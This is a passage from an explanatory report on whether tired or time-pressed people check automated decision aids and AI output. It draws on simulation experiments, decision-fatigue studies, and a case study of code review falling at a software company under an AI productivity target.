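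The extra care at night came with slower responses on the students' second task, which was to click on an icon whenever it appeared. They slowed down as the session went on, even with AFIRA's help, and rated the work as more effortful. The fuller version of AFIRA helped tired students most while it was running, and those who used it diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day. But when the researchers removed the aid for the last 40 minutes, these students had much more trouble diagnosing faults by hand at night than by day.

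### Reasons for caution

Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the comparison of errors is based on 32 decisions. A two-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a probability of about 0.04 for a difference at least this large if sleep loss had no effect. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, that probability would have been about 0.11. The evidence on checking is stronger because the researchers could compare each student's day and night sessions, with 18 correct diagnoses in each. But the rise from 92 to 97 percent is small and only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

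The conditions also encouraged care. As in the other Berlin experiments, the researchers had warned the students to check AFIRA's diagnoses. The students had volunteered, received 150 euros, and knew that the researchers were measuring how they coped at night. Most 40-minute blocks had only six faults, and a check took about 20 seconds. The researchers suggest that the students may have done some of the extra checking to stay awake. If so, it might disappear on a busy shift, when people already have plenty to do.

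The students were not severely impaired either, as their reactions on a simple alertness test were only about 5 percent slower at night. A doctor on her fourth night shift in a row may be much more impaired than a student who has stayed up once for an experiment. The result shows that sleepiness doesn't automatically make people rely more on an aid, but we can't infer from it what most tired workers do.

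### Five in the morning

A NASA-funded study by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, tested the effect of the time of day without keeping anyone up all night. Forty-nine volunteers used the same simulation, some at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m. (The early group had probably lost some sleep too, since they had to get up in time to reach the laboratory.)

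The early group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the afternoon group while waiting for a fault. When AFIRA gave its first wrong diagnosis, the early group also took more steps to test it than they had for a correct one, but the afternoon group did not. Both results resemble the Berlin finding, although the second is less certain because the difference in how the groups' checking changed could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

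However, the additional checks didn't lead to better repairs. When AFIRA's diagnosis was wrong, only about 17 percent of the volunteers' repair orders were right, with no clear difference between morning and afternoon. The figure was 89 percent when AFIRA was right, and 66 percent for a later fault that they had to diagnose without it. The early group did better only in the number of steps they took to diagnose the fault, although Clegg and colleagues write that their more active monitoring served them well in diagnosing it.

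Training may explain why checking worked in Berlin but failed in the American experiment. The Berlin students had four hours of instruction and had to pass a test the next day. The American volunteers had 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and one five-minute practice, two or three days before the experiment. Looking at a reading helps only if you know what it should be. In terms of the checking rule, the early group made more checks, but each was unlikely to correct the error.

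Most of the volunteers also did a second exercise at the other time of day, in which they simultaneously steered, managed fuel, answered radio calls and watched for warning lights. They did about as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m. on nearly everything. The exception was a red warning light, which they noticed 64 percent of the time in the early morning and 85 percent in the late afternoon. The gap appeared only when steering was difficult. Hockey's model would predict this, because people had generally rated monitoring as the least important of the four tasks.

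The two exercises suggest that tired people keep checking when they see it as part of their main job, and check less when it competes with something more important. If that is right, the same tired lawyer might check citations carefully when asked to verify a brief, but skip the checks when trying to finish writing one. However, the researchers compared many outcomes, so the red light result could be due to chance.

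### A day and a night awake

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 military personnel who were trained for the task searched sonar images of the sea floor for objects that might be threats. An automated system circled possible targets, some of them wrongly, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. They did this once while rested, at 7 a.m. or 6 p.m., then at about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, without sleep or caffeine in between.

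| Measure | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Main targets found | 79.0% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Minutes to finish | 103 | 84 | 73 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not change how often operators accepted false cues, but their analysis found the data about equally likely with or without a change. The evidence that tired operators still found as many targets is much stronger. However, the tired sessions always came last, so practice could have offset any harm from fatigue. Operators also finished those sessions sooner, which could be due to practice or to wanting to go to bed. The researchers did not report how long operators examined a circled object before deciding.

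Fatigue did seem to affect how well operators could judge their own work. The researchers scored how well each person's confidence separated right from wrong detections, on a scale from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The average fell from 0.75 when operators were rested to 0.70 the next morning. Operators had become slightly more confident in their false alarms. The navy uses such ratings to decide what equipment to send to inspect or neutralise an object, so misplaced confidence can lead it to send equipment to the wrong place. The same problem could affect anyone who double-checks only the answers they feel unsure about. When tired, they might check as many answers as usual but be worse at choosing which ones to check.

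### When there is nothing to check against

An experiment with human advisers gives some support to the first prediction. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), 96 students estimated the distances between pairs of European cities, saw another person's estimate, and then revised their own. Students who had stayed up all night gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, compared with 0.34 for those who had slept.

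Sleep loss mainly increased the weight students gave to the worse of two advisers, from 0.22 to 0.34. The weight on the better one rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, which could be chance. Students knew that the better adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people at the task and the worse one 52nd. The better adviser's estimates were off by an average of 16 percent and the worse one's by 55 percent. So tired students may have become less selective about whose advice they took.

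The tired students were not necessarily wrong to move further toward the weaker adviser's estimates. Their own first estimates were off by 52 percent, nearly as much as the adviser's, so going about halfway would have been reasonable. The rested students moved less than a quarter of the way and may have been the ones who used the advice badly. Häusser and colleagues also used a formula that ignores whether an estimate moved toward the advice or away from it, so some of the rise may reflect less consistent estimates rather than more trust, as with the hurried pathologists.

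The students also had no map, so they could not verify anything and could only decide how far to trust someone else. A loss of self-confidence could explain both this result and the Berlin one. Tired people who doubt their own judgement may recheck the evidence when it is on the screen and rely on the adviser when it isn't. Testing this would require giving the same tired people advice with and without the evidence needed to check it.

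### Noticing an error and learning from it

*The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), a review of earlier research, concluded that short-term sleep loss impairs people's ability to revise plans and deal with the unexpected. Their performance on complex, rule-based tasks was largely unaffected, apparently because they find such tasks interesting and try harder.

Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University study in which 26 adults spent six days in a sleep laboratory and 13 of them went 62 hours without sleep. All the participants saw a series of numbers and had to learn by trial and error which ones to respond to. The researchers then reversed the rule. Rested people learned the new rule within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived group still had almost no success after 40.

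Researchers call this weaker response to the results of one's choices "feedback blunting". *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* attributes it to difficulty linking a choice to its outcome, while reasoning stays mostly intact. Milder sleep loss may also have an effect. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people had trouble using negative feedback after only eight hours of deprivation. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* suggests that several nights of short sleep may leave people responsive to rewards but less able to combine feedback over time.

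In the university's press release, one of the researchers says that a sleep-deprived brain "simply can't process feedback". The experiment doesn't support such a broad claim, because its 13 participants had been awake for more than two days and had less than a second to respond to each number. An operator looking at a wrong diagnosis on a screen has more time to think and has usually slept more recently.

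The distinction still matters for automation. The Berlin students checked AFIRA's diagnoses by comparing readings with values they had already learned, which was mostly a rule-based task. Recognising that a previously reliable aid has started to fail is closer to adjusting to the reversed rule. A tired operator might catch one error and still go on trusting the aid. The Berlin experiment couldn't detect this because its only wrong diagnosis came at the end of the aided work. In the NASA-funded study, another fault followed the wrong diagnosis, but AFIRA was then unavailable, so nobody had to decide whether to trust it again. A better test would have the aid fail several times in one night.

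### Clinicians late in a shift

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions makes later ones worse. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, define it as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. If it occurs, accepting a decision aid's answer would be an obvious way to save effort.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings, where judges were much more likely to release prisoners early in the day or just after a food break. Critics argued that the effect was probably smaller than it looked. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, for example, pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer, who are usually denied parole, tended to have their cases heard last before a break.

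Similar patterns appear in medicine and finance. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Work pressure or differences between patients, rather than tiredness, could explain these patterns. A doctor who is running late may prescribe an antibiotic to save time, and afternoon patients may differ from morning patients. An analyst with many forecasts to issue has less time for each.

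Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a stricter test, with a plan published in advance. They studied nurses on Sweden's medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. They reasoned that a tired nurse would gather less information, and so would choose either her most frequent rating or a higher one to be safe. They compared nurses finishing a morning shift with colleagues who had just started the afternoon shift, while both were taking calls. Callers reached the nurses more or less at random, so differences between patients could not explain the result. They also compared calls before and after breaks.

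Neither prediction held. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This is strong evidence against a general decline in these ratings during an ordinary shift, but weaker evidence about checking, because the researchers inferred tiredness from hours worked and did not test whether each rating was right. A nurse could ask fewer questions, make more mistakes and still give the same mix of ratings. Andersson and colleagues also do not rule out smaller effects or effects in particular settings.

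The theory behind decision fatigue is also in doubt. Roy Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, and that using it up leaves people in a state called "ego depletion". In 2016, a project led by Martin Hagger tested this on more than 2,000 people in 23 laboratories and found an average effect close to zero. Another project, led by Kathleen Vohs and published in 2021, used 36 laboratories and also found almost no effect. These results make it unsafe to assume that people run out of the capacity to check, but they don't show that a 12-hour shift is harmless, because both projects tested short, demanding tasks.

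Other explanations don't require a resource that runs out. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* describes one in which people's motivation and attention shift elsewhere. *Intensive care physicians’ experiences of decision fatigue* describes another, in which mental fatigue signals that further effort may be worth less than other uses of the same attention. On either account, a tired person with a good enough reason could still check carefully, as the Berlin students did. Some clinicians say they do this. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* reports interviews with ten doctors and nurses who said they noticed the effects of fatigue during a shift and deliberately used strategies to keep their decisions sound. The interviews can't show whether the strategies worked.

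### Does supervising AI make people tired?

Searches up to October 2026 found no experiment comparing how tired and rested people check a chatbot's answers. Results from the Berlin simulation may not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot's report can take far longer to check than an AFIRA diagnosis.

There is slight evidence that tired people may rely more on surface impressions. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* reports an experiment in which sleep-deprived people rated an unattractive refrigerator lower in quality than rested people did. If they judge writing in the same way, they might accept a polished draft more readily, but judging a refrigerator is very different from judging a legal brief.

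Recent research on AI has focused on whether supervising the tools causes fatigue. Researchers from BCG and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced a kind of mental fatigue that the researchers call "AI brain fry". Workers who used several tools or oversaw several AI agents were most at risk.

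Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers who had to oversee AI closely, such as by reading and interpreting a model's text, put in 14 percent more mental effort. They also reported 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Some people with brain fry said they were making more small mistakes.

These are the workers' own accounts, and the survey doesn't show that oversight caused the fatigue. Jobs that require close oversight of AI may be harder in other ways, and exhausted people may find the same oversight more demanding. BCG also advises companies on how to introduce AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey didn't measure whether workers with brain fry missed more of an AI tool's errors.

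Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 staff. According to Rogelberg's description of the study, AI tools increased employees' workloads, gave them more information to process and blurred the boundary between work and free time. If so, people may be tired because they are doing more work rather than because checking is especially draining.

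Students reported a similar strain in *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026). Forty-seven said their eyes hurt after reading many AI explanations, and 32 said they had headaches, which they blamed on inaccurate information. Only six described restlessness after repeatedly checking the answers. Reading a textbook on a screen for as long might have hurt the students' eyes as much.

If checking does tire people, it may also make them worse at the work that follows. A worker who reads 50 drafts closely may be less likely to spot the error in the 51st, so it could be better to check only the drafts where a mistake would matter most. How many to check depends on how quickly accuracy falls over a day of checking, which neither the survey nor the student accounts measured.

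## How does market pressure for convenience shape the adoption of decision aids?

People rarely decide alone how much of a tool's output to check, because their employer chooses the tool, sets the targets and controls how much time they have. On one account, this leads to unchecked errors because buyers immediately see the time a tool saves but see its errors late or never. Managers therefore reward speed and use of the tool, vendors remove steps that slow people down, and firms copy their fastest rivals. Part of the loss from each error also falls on clients, patients or the public.

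The claim about who bears the loss matters most, because if firms bore all of it, those that skipped worthwhile checks would lose money and have a reason to stop.

### Who bears the loss from an error?

In the earlier example of the checking rule, a check costs 15 dollars' worth of time and prevents an average loss of 30 dollars, so society gains 15. If the worker who would do the check bears only a fifth of the loss, she would spend 15 dollars' worth of time to save herself 6 dollars, so she skips it. Checking is worth her time only if she bears at least half of the loss. If she already knows exactly how often the tool is wrong, a warning about its accuracy won't change her mind.

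This assumes that she also bears the whole cost of the check. An employee on an hourly wage with no output target loses little by checking. If the check costs her only 5 dollars, it is worth her while even if she bears just a sixth of the loss. An output target raises her cost again, because checking takes time from the work her manager judges her on. The target can therefore stop her from checking even if the tool's error rate and the penalty for mistakes stay the same.

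Competition can raise the cost further. Suppose a firm that checks delivers later and loses 5 dollars' worth of business per job to a faster rival. Checking now costs the firm 20 dollars, so it must bear two-thirds of the loss before checking pays. Society doesn't lose those 5 dollars, because the rival gains them, and if every firm checked, none would lose business this way. (If clients benefit from earlier delivery, part of the 5 dollars is a real cost of checking.)

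Liability raises a firm's share of the loss, but only for errors that someone traces to the firm. If injured clients recover their full losses in four cases out of ten, the firm bears 40 percent of the loss on average, or 12 dollars in the example, which is still less than the cost of the check. Liability can also reward accepting a tool's advice rather than checking it, as the mock jurors' leniency towards doctors who accepted an AI tool's standard advice suggests.

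Reputation discourages bad work best when clients can recognise it and might otherwise come back. It does little to prevent a misread precedent in a brief that wins anyway.

Even rare professional discipline can have a large effect. In the example, a wrong answer costs 1,000 dollars, of which the worker bears 200. If one uncorrected error in 200 leads to a suspension that costs her 80,000 dollars, her average loss per error rises by 400 dollars to 600, the equivalent of 60 percent of the total. A check then saves her 18 dollars and is worth doing. But if one error in 20 led to a suspension, she would bear over four times the actual loss, and would do many checks that cost more than the losses they prevent.

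Insurance can make a firm more or less likely to check an AI tool's output. A firm that bears 60 percent of the loss has a reason to check, but loses most of that reason if an insurer covers the loss. The insurer can restore it by raising premiums after claims, making the firm pay the first part of each claim, or requiring checks as a condition of cover.

These sums show the direction of the incentives but not how strongly people respond to them. In the experiments on effort, paying people for accuracy had mixed effects.

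Uncertain liability can also stop firms from using tools at all, even good ones. According to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, which uses official EU figures for 2025, 54 percent of firms that had considered AI gave unclear legal consequences as a reason for not using it, while only 18 percent said it wasn't useful.

### What buyers see first

PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes a survey of small and medium-sized businesses in which speed was the most widely cited benefit of AI, and 72 percent of AI users agreed that they got work done faster. Of all the businesses surveyed, 14 percent said customers now paid them to fix AI-generated output. Some customers had evidently saved by using AI and then had to pay for repairs, although these may have been to dull prose rather than to errors.

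Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that developers who took up AI tools showed a much larger gain in visible activity than in finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools recorded 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (packaged versions of a program). Across four software marketplaces, the number of new apps increased, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

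Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This is low. A simplified version of such a model, with AI output A and human effort H equally important and both starting at 1, is:

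final output = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

If A doubles and H stays the same, final output rises by 21 percent. If A grows tenfold, final output rises by 26 percent, and further growth in A adds almost nothing. A manager who counts commits could therefore believe that a tool has nearly tripled output when releases have risen by less than a third. Because people are the bottleneck, a manager who wants more releases can either hire more reviewers or ask for less review.

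The study can't show which of these options managers choose. Slow growth in releases might even be reassuring if it means people still review AI-written code carefully enough to hold it back. Developers may also have had no reason to publish more often. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

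Hospitals may buy a decision aid because someone pays them to use it. In 1998, US regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying extra for the software's use, whether or not it improved results. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with such software and 130,000 read without it, and found no improvement in accuracy.

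Buying for convenience can also turn out well. A hospital that adopted the AI from the Swedish MASAI trial just to save its radiologists time would have made a good choice for patients too, because radiologists in the trial found more cancers with it.

### A company that asked for twice the output

The closest look at how a demand for speed affects checking comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

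*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
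| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but announcing the demand for doubled output had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use raised output to about 1.5 times its original level, and changes across the company account for the rest of the increase. The demand seems to have worked mainly by getting people to use the tools.

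Reviewers couldn't keep up with the total number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a full review took more work. If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods as the totals, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

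Human review became less common for all code. After the target, AI-written code was as likely as other code to get a human review when the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, so reviewers don't seem to have trusted it more. They hadn't become lazy either. The decline looks more like a shortage of time than automation complacency in an individual reviewer.

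The target may have made the shortage worse. It counted merged pull requests, so an engineer who spent an hour reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to her own total. The company also let more work bypass its human reviewers instead of speeding them up. In 2026, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received human comments still took more than 73 hours from start to finish, compared with about 63 before the surge. He and colleagues had no comparison company, however, so they can't say how much review would have fallen with the same tools but no target.

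The automated reviews replaced some of the lost scrutiny, but their value is uncertain because an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the tool that wrote the code. Tests can also miss errors. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests.

### Did less review let more errors through?

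He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality here, because the company had changed the review that decides what gets merged. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly.

A low revert rate could mean that the code was sound or that nobody noticed the errors. Suppose 4 percent of merged changes contain a serious defect and engineers find and undo half of those changes, giving a revert rate of 2 percent. If 8 percent contain a serious defect but engineers find and undo only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2 percent. People who review less code may well notice fewer errors, so the rate is hardest to interpret when review is falling.

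Engineers can also repair a faulty change by writing another one instead of undoing it. At the level of AI use in April 2026, pull requests that fixed bugs had risen to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of these may have fixed old bugs that nobody previously had time for. To test for new bugs, the researchers looked at what engineers did in the two weeks after each of their changes was merged. Engineers were more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same amount, which suggests that they were busier overall and not just with repairs.

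Other damage takes longer to appear. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research on open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. That research found short-term gains in speed but also more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. Developers are unlikely to revert a change only because it will slow future work.

The revert figures are decent evidence that quality didn't collapse, but weak evidence that the company could safely go without the missing reviews. If those reviews rarely caught anything serious, the company was right to drop them. It could find out by asking experienced engineers to examine a random sample of merged changes, including some that no human had reviewed.

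### Who reviews code outside the company?

Open-source projects are a clearer case of one person saving time by making work for others, because contributors can write code in minutes and leave volunteers to review and maintain it. He et al. cite research finding that AI-assisted output left more of the maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use were formally reviewed by someone other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For "fleet operators", a group with especially heavy signs of automation, the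 rate fell below 30 percent. It had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the analysis detected any AI-written pull requests, so automation can't explain all of the difference.

### Rewarding people for using the tool

Some employers reward AI use directly. Abdullahi (2026), in *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*, reports that Meta now grades employees on how well they use AI. VKTR describes a company of 250 people that rates how effectively staff use and champion AI, on a scale from "does not demonstrate" to "role model". Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, went further and dismissed engineers who hadn't adopted AI tools, as He and colleagues note.

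Evaluating employees on their use of AI need not discourage them from checking its answers. A manager who judges how well they use it could give credit for catching its mistakes. Counting how much they use it is riskier, because the count rises when they ask the tool for another answer but not when they open the original document.

Employees may respond to a count of their AI use even if it is not officially part of their appraisal. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon told employees that their use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, would not affect performance reviews, but several said they worried that managers watched it anyway. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some staff had an AI tool do unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. That wastes money but does little harm if nobody acts on the results.

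Employers can also cut back on AI use. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that Accenture asked its consultants to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails because costs had risen sharply. But a company's AI bills don't include the cost of errors it hasn't noticed.

These reports cover a handful of companies, mostly large technology companies. They show that usage pressure exists, but not how common it is or whether people under it check AI output less.

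### Do vendors remove the steps that make people check?

Vendors have a reason to make checking optional, because they earn more when people use their tools more, and their standard terms usually leave the user responsible for the accuracy of the output.

Coding tools have changed as market pressure for convenience would predict. The first widely used ones suggested code as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. Later tools were agents that wrote and edited code alongside the programmer. The newest can take on a task alone and return a finished pull request. Demirer and colleagues estimate that commits rose by 40 percent with the first kind of tool, 140 percent with the second added, and 180 percent with all three.

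Each generation of coding tools gave people fewer occasions to look at the code, but that doesn't prove that vendors sacrificed checking for sales. Reviewing one finished change may be a better check than approving fifty fragments, because the reviewer can see how the parts fit together. Programmers also had an obvious reason to want tools that did more of the work.

A vendor may lose users if people dislike designs that make them check AI advice. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A vendor guided by user ratings would probably drop those designs. Still, people may accept an extra step that gives them some control, as Dietvorst's volunteers did when they could adjust an algorithm's forecasts.

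### Has adoption looked like a race?

AI has not spread through whole industries as quickly as one would expect if every firm had to match its fastest rival. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it within six months (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In May, the share already using it was about 40 percent in the information sector and 34 percent in finance, with no significant change in either since December. In the European Union, 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier (The Sofia Globe, *Eurostat*, 2025).

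Other counts are much higher because they measure different things. The Census figures count each business once, whether it is a two-person shop or a bank. When businesses are weighted by employment, US adoption was 32 percent between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve comparison in which about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, while 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. The 78 percent includes everyone at those firms, even where most staff never use the tools.

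Growth in AI use is also easy to misread because the survey question changed. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that business use had flattened, based on an older question about AI "in producing goods and services". In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, so the earlier and later figures aren't comparable.

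Even on the higher counts of adoption, most adopters use AI in only part of their work. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found from the Census survey that 57 percent of adopters used AI in no more than three business functions, and 66 percent used it only to help with tasks, not to replace or create them. Garcia Luna (2026) reports in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that most firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to their operations. These firms don't appear to feel much pressure to match a faster rival.

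But these figures record whether a firm uses AI, not how heavily the firm relies on it. The company that He and colleagues studied had already adopted AI by July 2025, when it spent $42 a month per active developer on one of its coding tools. By April 2026 it was spending $856. Adoption statistics would show no change over those nine months, although human review had fallen sharply since the target. A race could therefore be under way in software while most other industries move slowly.

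### Convenience as a benefit

Saving time is valuable in itself, and workers often seek to do it without any push from management. In a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey of small-business workers, reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19 percent said employees exploring tools on their own had driven most of the AI adoption at their workplace, while 11 percent credited guidance from the organisation. Only 6 percent of those who used AI said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement.

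Workers may also use some of the time they save to check their work. When AI saved time or improved quality, 43 percent of workers in the same survey used the gain for learning, planning or reviewing existing work, and 28 percent used it to avoid extra hours. The survey doesn't separate reviewing from learning and planning, and the Chamber represents businesses, so the figures only hint that convenience and care can go together. Few small firms seem to have rules for how employees use AI. In a Goldman Sachs survey of owners who had been through its business training programme, 74 percent of those using AI had no formal policy on this, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

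Buyers may be slow to abandon AI tools that don't help. Accenture did retreat from AI-written emails, but @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, in which 69 percent of the firms used AI and 89 percent of all firms said it had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. Even if every firm without AI gave that answer, so did at least five in six of those using it. Yet the executives expected adoption to rise to 75 percent within three years. They may be right to wait for better tools, but firms that keep a tool for years without a measurable benefit probably won't be quick to drop one because of errors they can't see.

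## What makes people check more, and what does it cost?

The easiest remedy is to tell people to check, but in experiments this has done little. Skitka tested it in a second study with her flight simulation and its fallible monitor, using 48 students who worked alone and 48 pairs. She told a third of the crews that they could verify the monitor's directives, and another third that they must. The rest also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and what omission and commission errors are. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

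The prompt made no difference. Of the six wrong directives, crews who knew they could verify followed 3.84 on average, and crews ordered to verify followed 3.31, a gap that could be due to chance. Crews who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. Explaining the problem cut commission errors by about a third, but these crews still followed more than four in ten of the wrong directives. It didn't reduce omission errors, perhaps because a missed event comes with no directive to remind people of the lesson. Skitka compared crews only on these two kinds of error, so the lesson may also have made them slower or more inclined to reject good directives.

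### Making people answer for accuracy

Accountability should make people check more because they bear more of the loss if they miss an error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 by telling some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who had to answer for their speed or their tracking did not show this improvement. An employer who holds staff to an output target also makes them accountable, but for quantity rather than for accuracy or overall performance.

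The result didn't carry over clearly to professionals. Accountability made no significant difference to the airline pilots tested by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, perhaps because they already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. The study had only 25 pilots, so it could also have missed a moderate effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious.

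Accountability can also backfire if people are judged on how a decision looks instead of whether it was right, as a doctor might be by a jury that favours doctors who follow an AI tool. To avoid this, an employer would have to review a sample of both accepted and rejected advice, which takes an expert's time.

### Training in which the aid fails

People who have only been told that an aid can fail may not act on the warning until they see it fail. In the Berlin experiment by Bahner and colleagues, half the students trained with AFIRA in a session where it failed to flag two of ten faults. These students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how many they had found. The other half trained with an aid that made no mistakes.

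The first time AFIRA missed a fault in the main session, 18 percent of the students who had seen it fail in training overlooked the fault too, compared with 80 percent of the others. At the second miss, the figures were 18 and 22 percent. The second group had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the first had learned in training. Each group had only about ten people, but the first difference is too large to put down to chance. Learning from a missed fault does little harm in a simulation, but in a hospital a patient could die as a result of the miss.

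Students who had seen AFIRA miss faults in training looked at the system more often when no alarm was showing, with 19 mouse clicks a minute instead of 14, but they checked AFIRA's diagnoses no more thoroughly than other students and were about as likely to accept the wrong one. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch the system more closely between alarms. A law firm that trains its staff with examples of cases a chatbot has invented might therefore do little to make them look for real cases it has misdescribed.

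*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, but showing people a suitable failure can plausibly make errors rarer. In the later Berlin experiment, students who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start were less likely to accept the final wrong one. This approach takes training time and extra monitoring afterwards, which are wasted if the aid hardly ever fails in the way people were shown.

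### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to interrupt people as they make a decision, with what designers call "cognitive forcing functions". The usual one is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, in the hope that they will then investigate any disagreement.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary ones, and its analysis included 199 online workers. Each worker looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. The ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also stated the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. In the forcing designs, workers had to give their own answer first, wait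 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

The table shows how often workers picked the right ingredient. The second row is estimated from the other two, assuming a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

| Suggestions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

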